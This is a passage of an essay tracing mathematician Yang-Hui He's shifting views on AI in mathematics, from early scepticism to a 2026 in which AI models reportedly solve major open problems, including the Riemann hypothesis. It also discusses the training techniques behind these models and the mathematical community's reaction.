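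Yang-Hui He shared some of their unease, although he called himself a fanatic for machine learning in mathematics. *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?* (Harris, 2025) reports that he marvelled that language models were doing mathematics so well "without any understanding of mathematics", and then asked, "Where is our place?" He also told the audience that AI was still far from replacing mathematicians, since none of the hundreds of papers of the past decade had passed the Birch Test.

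Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton, was more confident. He expected models to train continuously against proof checkers, as AlphaProof had, without people marking their solutions. He thought AI could then write the questions too, and eventually the papers and peer reviews. Skuse reports in *Mathematicians’ New Best Friend?* that Arora was already working on Goedel-Prover, an open-source language model that writes formal proofs. Arora even guessed that AI would be good at making conjectures, "the creative part".

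Arora's case is much stronger for proofs than for conjectures. A proof checker can verify whether an argument is valid, which gives the model the feedback it needs to improve at proving. No program can yet check whether a conjecture is worth studying. For conjectures, Arora relied on the lesson of the previous ten years that what people expect to be hard for AI often turns out to be easy. This is a reason to distrust confident claims that AI will never have good taste, but it does not explain how AI would acquire it.

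Maia Fraser, a mathematician at the University of Ottawa who works on machine learning, did not dispute what AI could do but worried about the speed of the changes, some of which might happen by default before anyone had asked whether people wanted them. Fraser thought AI would take mathematicians out of the loop only if they chose to step out, and therefore advised young researchers to decide what they value in being a mathematician and to protect it.

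Mathematicians have some of this power. They decide what their journals publish, what a doctoral thesis must show and whom their departments hire. They have much less control over how fast the models improve. OpenAI, which had commissioned FrontierMath, would still have built its next model if the thirty mathematicians in Berkeley had all stayed at home. Fraser's advice is more useful for preserving a way of working than for controlling how fast AI advances.

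Fraser also raised the question of money. Musser, who moderated the panel, reports in *When AI Can Do It All* that Fraser doubted the public would go on valuing mathematicians once AI could do mathematics without them. Nobody on the panel had a good answer. Arora compared mathematics to chess, which is more popular than ever although computers have been better at it for 25 years. But chess grandmasters can earn money because spectators enjoy watching people play, and very few people would pay to watch someone do mathematics.

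Yang-Hui He said that he longed to see the Riemann hypothesis proved and did not mind whether God, an oracle or Terence Tao supplied the proof. If mathematicians had to "become priests to oracles", he said, so be it. This longing can coexist with his earlier unease, and he felt both. Someone who has wondered about a problem for decades gains a great deal from reading the solution, whoever wrote it, but may lose a profession if solutions always come from elsewhere.

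### Priests to oracles

Yang-Hui He set out the forecast more carefully in *Mathematics: The Rise of the Machines*, the November essay based on his Royal Institution lecture. He expected human expertise and AI to work together in all three of his directions in the near future. After Berkeley, he wrote, the consensus was that using the models often felt like talking to "an experienced colleague", whereas the earlier comparison had been to a graduate student.

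Full mechanisation was "still quite far" away because three steps were missing. An AI would have to find new problems by itself, both in mathematical data and in the literature, and find proofs that a much larger Mathlib could verify. It would also have to judge how much a result matters in the whole of mathematics and its history, and carry out all three steps as one automatic process.

He was most hopeful about proofs. He thought auto-formalisation might come "in the not too distant future", and that AI might then learn to find proofs of major open problems by practising, though eighteen months earlier he had still been thinking in terms of decades. He also wrote that a fifth tier of FrontierMath would consist of open problems, and that "the frightening thing is that we are not too far from this".

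He was more cautious about AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that writes programs and improves them by trial and error. Researchers had tried it on 67 mathematical problems, which he saw as exploration on a new scale. But he noted that the goal in these problems was to find better numerical bounds or counterexamples, which suits a program that searches by writing code. The results are weaker evidence of how it would do on problems that need a new concept.

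So he expected AI to take on open problems fairly soon and to run mathematics by itself only much later, if ever, though he gave no year for either. The two forecasts are compatible, because a machine can solve a famous problem without being able to pose a good one.

The essay ends with a "hypothetical distant future" in which AI settles every major conjecture, proposes new ones and maps out new fields. He argued that human mathematicians would still be valuable as priests who interpret the oracle for everyone else. Mathematics departments could study AI's proofs, just as philosophers have analysed Plato and literary scholars have analysed Shakespeare for centuries. In Heidelberg he had credited the idea to a friend in an English department, who said that professors there write commentary on Shakespeare and find it very interesting.

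This view has some merit. Mathematicians already spend much of their time trying to understand other people's proofs, which can take years if a proof is difficult. Later authors shorten the proof, find the idea that makes it work and use that idea elsewhere. This work would still be worth doing if a machine had written the first version.

But the comparison has weaknesses. Plato and Shakespeare left a fixed number of works, which scholars have had centuries to read, while an AI could produce proofs faster than all the world's mathematicians could read them. The priests would have to choose which proofs deserved attention, and in the fully mechanised future the AI would be better at that too. Philosophers also write their own philosophy, not just commentary on Plato, so a mathematics department that only wrote commentary would have given up more than a philosophy department has.

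The greater difficulty is that an oracle needs priests only when it is hard to understand, and a language model, unlike Shakespeare, can answer questions about the work. Arora told the Heidelberg audience that he already reads papers this way, and that after five or ten minutes of questioning a good model he understands a paper very well. If AI becomes the best mathematician, it may well become the best teacher of mathematics too. People might still prefer to learn from a person, and some would enjoy working out the explanation themselves. These are real reasons to keep mathematicians, but they depend on what people like and will pay for, and the comparison with Plato does not establish either.

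At the start of the essay, Yang-Hui He left AI's influence on civilisation to AI researchers, sociologists and philosophers. This is a reasonable limit for a short survey written for mathematicians, but it means he described the priests' work without saying who would employ them, which is what the young researchers in Heidelberg had been asking.

### "I just want to know the answers"

*Can AI make mathematics more human?*, published by Scientific American in August 2026, is a translation of an older interview from the German magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*. Yang-Hui He mentions that a fifth phase of FrontierMath, on significant open problems, has started, and Epoch AI's *AI in math* dates the launch of that problem set to 27 January 2026. He also says that AI could soon make a mathematical breakthrough. The interview therefore probably took place early in 2026, and his statements belong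 with those of the previous autumn.

He was sure that AI would help solve important open problems. "I think we're already close", he said, pointing to FrontierMath, where AI had solved about 10% of the Berkeley problems within a month. That score could not support his forecast by itself, since the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, but he was arguing from how quickly the score had been rising.

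He also described two benefits unrelated to famous conjectures. Specialists in different fields of mathematics often cannot follow one another, but he had found that they could talk about data and patterns, and he thought AI was making mathematics more human in this respect. The second benefit was that AI could recover forgotten results. When a colleague had a very technical question about the monster group, an enormous finite group, a language model led them to the answer in a theorem deep in an old treatise. He said conventional search tools would never have found it. He liked the thought that no mathematician's work would be lost any more, because AI would retain it after people had forgotten it.

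When the interviewer asked whether a possible AI breakthrough worried him, he said "Not at all", and that he did not need to prove the theorems himself. He compared mathematics to the music of Bach, which he had not composed but could listen to all day. This comparison is more modest than the one with Plato, and therefore more convincing, because a person can listen to music without a department or a salary.

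He still believed that people would be indispensable for interpreting results and deciding "what is interesting and why". But judging significance was the last of the missing steps he had listed in his essay, and he had imagined a future in which AI could do that too.

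## 2026: AI solves open problems and the forecast is revised

At the start of 2026, Yang-Hui He still assessed AI much as he had in 2024. In his slides for the VaNTAGe online seminar, he called pattern detection the "one (only?) sure thing" that AI can do better than people. But by his own account, he had been telling people since January that DeepMind would announce a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem by the end of the year. This Millennium Prize Problem is to determine whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. He knew that Javier Gómez-Serrano, a leading expert on such breakdowns, had been working with the company.

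In a paper on murmurations dated 11 March, He and three colleagues are more cautious, writing that "we are a long way from fully non-human AI mathematicians". They may have written that sentence well before 2026, because the same passage begins with remarks from a workshop in July 2023, and the reference list includes a website they consulted on the workshop's last day. But they added references from 2026 and left the sentence in, so they presumably still agreed with it.

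Yang-Hui He also published a commentary in *Nature* (volume 654) with Mikhail Burtsev and three other colleagues on how AI was changing discovery in mathematics and physics. A few months later he called the commentary outdated. On 28 May he gave a seminar in Oxford, and the abstract (Yang-Hui He, 2026) still describes his usual three directions and the detection of patterns. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* (2026) dates the turning point to mid-May, when it became clear that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics.

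In September he spoke at Tsinghua University in Beijing, at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of Shing-Tung Yau's proof. He finished the written version of the lecture, *Calabi-Yau at 50*, in November. By then he thought 2026 might be the most significant year in mathematics since Euclid.

### Why the models improved

Yang-Hui He writes that AI's reasoning ability went through a "phase transition" in eight or nine months. He attributes this to several techniques that matured at the same time.

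One approach is to have many copies of a model work together, with some writing proofs and others checking them. The checks matter because errors accumulate over a long proof. If each step is 99% reliable, a 100-step proof is correct only about 37% of the time. If checkers catch nine in ten errors and those errors are fixed, the figure rises to about 90%.

Models also learned to call outside programs such as Python and Lean, so they no longer have to guess at arithmetic as ChatGPT once did.

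Training changed too. Developers used to rely heavily on people to rate a model's answers. In mathematics they can instead reward the model whenever a program confirms that an answer is correct, as Lean did in AlphaProof's training. One such training method, Group Relative Policy Optimisation, has the model attempt the same problem several times. Each attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, and the method compares it with the group's mean reward $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$:

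$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Training then makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If two attempts out of eight are correct, and a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0, then $A_i$ is about 1.73 for the correct attempts and −0.58 for the wrong ones. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, there is no difference to learn from, so the most useful problems are those the model solves some of the time. Yang-Hui He describes the method as a way for a system to grade its own intermediate steps, and suggests this as a working definition of reasoning. However, the basic version grades only whole attempts, and grading the steps requires an additional judge.

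Finally, developers began using much more computing power to answer each question, which lets the model reason for longer and try more approaches. Previously, most computing power had gone into training.

He considers auto-formalisation, the translation of ordinary mathematics into Lean, one of the main reasons everything else happened so fast. In the week before his lecture, Claude completed Kevin Buzzard's project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. It took eleven days and produced about 14 million lines of Lean. Buzzard pointed out that Claude had taken a somewhat different route through the literature, so his team still had work to do. In October the company Axiom published a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, a project that Yang-Hui He had proposed in 2024 and said would take years.

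He does not estimate how much each technique contributed, which would be difficult because they depend on one another. For example, thinking for longer helps a model much more if its attempts can be checked. This dependence is also why he no longer sees his three directions as separate. Language models were once the least mature of the three, but in his view they have "swallowed" the other two.

### Ninety per cent and ten per cent

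He relied on FrontierMath as the best measure of the change. On Tier 4, the research-level problems he had helped write in Berkeley, the best models scored close to zero in April 2025 and about 10% that October. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable had reached 90%, and OpenAI's latest models scored a little higher. He concluded that AI could solve a typical well-defined research problem in any branch of mathematics 90% of the time without help.

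This goes further than the score allows, because somebody had already solved every Tier 4 problem. On open problems the results were much lower. In May about 500 mathematicians and physicists met in five cities to write open problems for FrontierMath. The proposers and referees graded each problem in advance by how much a solution would matter. By the autumn, ten of the 49 had solutions:

| Grade | Problems | Solved |
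|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 22 | 6 |
| Solid result | 18 | 2 |
| Major advance | 6 | 1 |
| Breakthrough | 3 | 1 |

AI solved five of the ten alone, and people working with AI solved the other five. The major advance (a counterexample in the theory of committee elections) and the breakthrough (on proving that numbers are irrational) both needed people, so AI's solo solutions were all in the two lower grades. Its unaided success rate was about 10%, the same as on Tier 4 a year earlier. But nobody had solved these problems before, and many had been used to test AI for only a few months.

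### Three landmark results

Yang-Hui He lists five major results from the summer of 2026. In the earliest, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than $n$. The model showed that it can grow faster than that. Pagel notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) that mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. The method interested Yang-Hui He most, because the model used algebraic number theory, which specialists in such problems rarely did. The mathematician Will Sawin later found a better proof.

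In July, Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which states that a map defined by polynomials can be reversed by another polynomial map if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. The determinant measures how much the map stretches a small region around each point. For example, the map that sends $(x, y)$ to $(x+y^2, y)$ has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map that sends $(x, y)$ to $(x-y^2, y)$ reverses it. Fable found a counterexample for three or more variables. Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, describes it as the length of a tweet, so checking it was much easier than finding it. The case of two variables is still open, and Yang-Hui He has spent a month discussing it with chatbots.

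He heard about the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem at about 5 a.m. on the day of his lecture. He had predicted the right problem and the right year but the wrong company, as the solution came from OpenAI. He admitted to "some surprise" and listed the result as unconfirmed, crediting both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a stronger result. As Pagel explains, they proved that the equations can break down without any outside force driving the fluid.

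Yang-Hui He found it reassuring that serious mathematicians had prompted nearly all of these results, because they knew what to ask and could recognise an answer. He mentions one exception, an amateur who solved Erdős problem 1196. Nature identifies the amateur as Liam Price, who had no formal training in mathematics and had not yet been to university. Price used ChatGPT, and the solution's strategy surprised specialists. This exception weakens the reassurance, because Price did not need a mathematician's judgement to choose the question. Erdős had already published it, and the same list contains hundreds more.

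### Szegedy and the Birch Test reconsidered

Yang-Hui He now writes that Christian Szegedy's date of 2030, which he had once called over-optimistic, "appears to have been conservative". He has also stopped comparing AI with the twelve-year-old Terence Tao. He used to add that people should start to worry when AI reached the level of Tao at sixteen.

He calls his 2024 review "grossly outdated". He recalls saying then that language models might transform research "one day in the foreseeable future", but the preprint was less optimistic and put new mathematics from such models "many decades" away. He has now decided to report rather than predict, because any prediction would be out of date almost as soon as he wrote it. He still offers some forecasts, however, writing that he does not think mathematicians are about to lose their jobs.

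His new verdict on the Birch Test is harder to accept. He observes that the summer's landmark results are automatic, interpretable and non-trivial, and says he has yet to ask whether they make Birch happy. Yet earlier in the same text he writes that no major conjecture raised by AI has passed the test.

The test was designed for conjectures, but these results answer questions people had already asked. Erdős posed the unit distance problem, and the Jacobian conjecture was on Stephen Smale's well-known list of problems. The results are far more important than Aristotle's solutions to two Erdős problems, but by the same standard they too only "almost" pass the test. It is also doubtful whether they were automatic in his stricter sense, since he writes that each began with mathematicians who cared about the question.

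### 6 October and the call to slow down

While Yang-Hui He was still writing up his lecture, OpenAI released hundreds of new results on 6 October. He counts 722 papers on 372 open problems. A New York Times headline, listed in the notes to Radiolab's *Math Vs Machine*, gives 377 problems.

Mathematicians called the release the "Mathpocalypse". According to Yang-Hui He, they generally agree that the papers range from work worthy of a Fields Medal to claims that are wrong. He thinks they were upset mainly because OpenAI had neither checked all the papers nor translated all of them into Lean. Pagel reports that just under half of the results OpenAI released in 2026 came with Lean proofs.

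He prefers the way Anthropic handled a result in August. A Claude model had found a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, a consistent way of describing it with complex numbers. The paper was about 120 pages long, and Claude then translated the entire proof into Lean. He believes mathematicians accepted the result because of this translation, and he expects them to referee other long proofs the same way.

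For years, Andrew Wiles had calmly answered Yang-Hui He's enthusiasm for AI with counterexamples. At lunch shortly after the release, Wiles told him, "I think I have chosen a good time to retire." On 21 October, the Economist published a podcast about the Mathpocalypse with Yang-Hui He and James Maynard, Wiles's successor at Oxford.

Tao had long been one of the most influential supporters of AI in mathematics, but he was increasingly troubled. Howlett reports that in July Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". Yang-Hui He now shows a slide that contrasts David Hilbert's 1930 motto, "We must know, we will know", with Tao's "We have to slow down".

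Other mathematicians went further. Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, reports that 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society wrote to its president in September, asking him to declare an AI emergency. They expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of development and its implications for humanity, and about 500 mathematicians later endorsed the letter. On 29 October, about 300 people met at the society's London headquarters, and another 700 joined online, to discuss how mathematics should respond. Ben Green, one of the organisers, said in his opening remarks that he saw "the potential for a golden age" but also a threat to much of what mathematicians value (Plus Maths, *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*, 2026).

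Yang-Hui He shares some of these concerns. He describes OpenAI as a private company with no obligation to academic rigour, and he thinks AI companies took up mathematics to advertise that their products can be verified. He does not say in *Calabi-Yau at 50* whether he agrees with Tao about slowing down. He replies that mathematicians have gained an "unbelievably capable assistant" and that people must still decide what is worth asking. For the possibility that AI eventually does that too, he returns to his comparison with the humanities, though the far future he had in mind in 2025 now "does not seem so far". His replies address fears for mathematics but not the letter's wider fear for humanity.

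### The Riemann hypothesis

*Calabi-Yau at 50* still treats the Riemann hypothesis as open. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he had proved it with Claude.

The hypothesis limits how far the primes can stray from their expected distribution. A refinement of Gauss's estimate, written $\mathrm{li}(x)$, approximates the number of primes up to $x$ by adding up $1/\ln t$ for $t$ up to $x$. If the hypothesis is true, the error is less than $\sqrt{x}\,\ln x/(8\pi)$ for every $x$ above 2,657. For a million, the limit is about 550 and the actual error is about 130. Before the proof, people could check this limit for as many values as they liked, but they couldn't be sure it held for the rest.

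Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several proof checkers. According to *数学进入了一个新纪元* (龙, 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities also confirmed that the statement in the code is the Riemann hypothesis. Three months earlier, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, 2026) had mentioned an attempt by Claude at the same problem among results that illustrated the power and the limitations of AI.

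Written out for people, the proof would fill more than 250,000 pages, and nobody has read it. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, so this does not count as one. Yang-Hui He's own remark that "an oracle is not mathematics" seems to support them. But he was talking about networks that gave an answer without any argument. Claude produced a complete argument, and mathematicians can take it apart. Maynard suggests that AI should first compress it to a manageable size, so that people can grasp the overall structure. Yau expects them to understand it fully within five years, as 韩 (2026) reports in *数学家借助AI证明黎曼猜想？*

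Yang-Hui He does not seem to have commented publicly on the proof, although he said in Heidelberg that he longed for one. The proof is 250,000 pages long, which would leave a lot of work for the mathematicians he described as "priests to oracles".

### Can AI raise the next great problem?

Yau told reporters after the announcement that AI was good at solving problems but could not pose the central ones, because that takes great creativity. His colleague Xu Wenqiang was more careful, saying that AI had not yet produced an idea as original as Riemann's use of complex analysis to study primes.

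Some of Yang-Hui He's colleagues think AI will never be creative enough to create new fields, but he describes himself as "more neutral". He argues that solving open problems already takes creativity and ingenuity, and sees no reason why AI could not build on this to create them.

Long proofs give his view some support. To prove a distant result, a model has to guess intermediate statements before it can prove them, and each guess is a small conjecture. But the model can judge these guesses by whether they help prove the result, while a conjecture like Riemann's has no such result to be judged against.

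It might be possible to judge a conjecture by its consequences instead. Pagel points out that mathematicians spent a century proving results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". A program that proves theorems quickly could derive the consequences of each of a million candidate conjectures and keep the most fruitful. It would also have to try hard to refute them, because anything follows from a false statement. This method would measure a conjecture's usefulness and might miss its beauty, but usefulness is a large part of what mathematicians value in the Riemann hypothesis. Yau's claim that AI cannot pose such problems is therefore too strong, although no AI has yet posed one.
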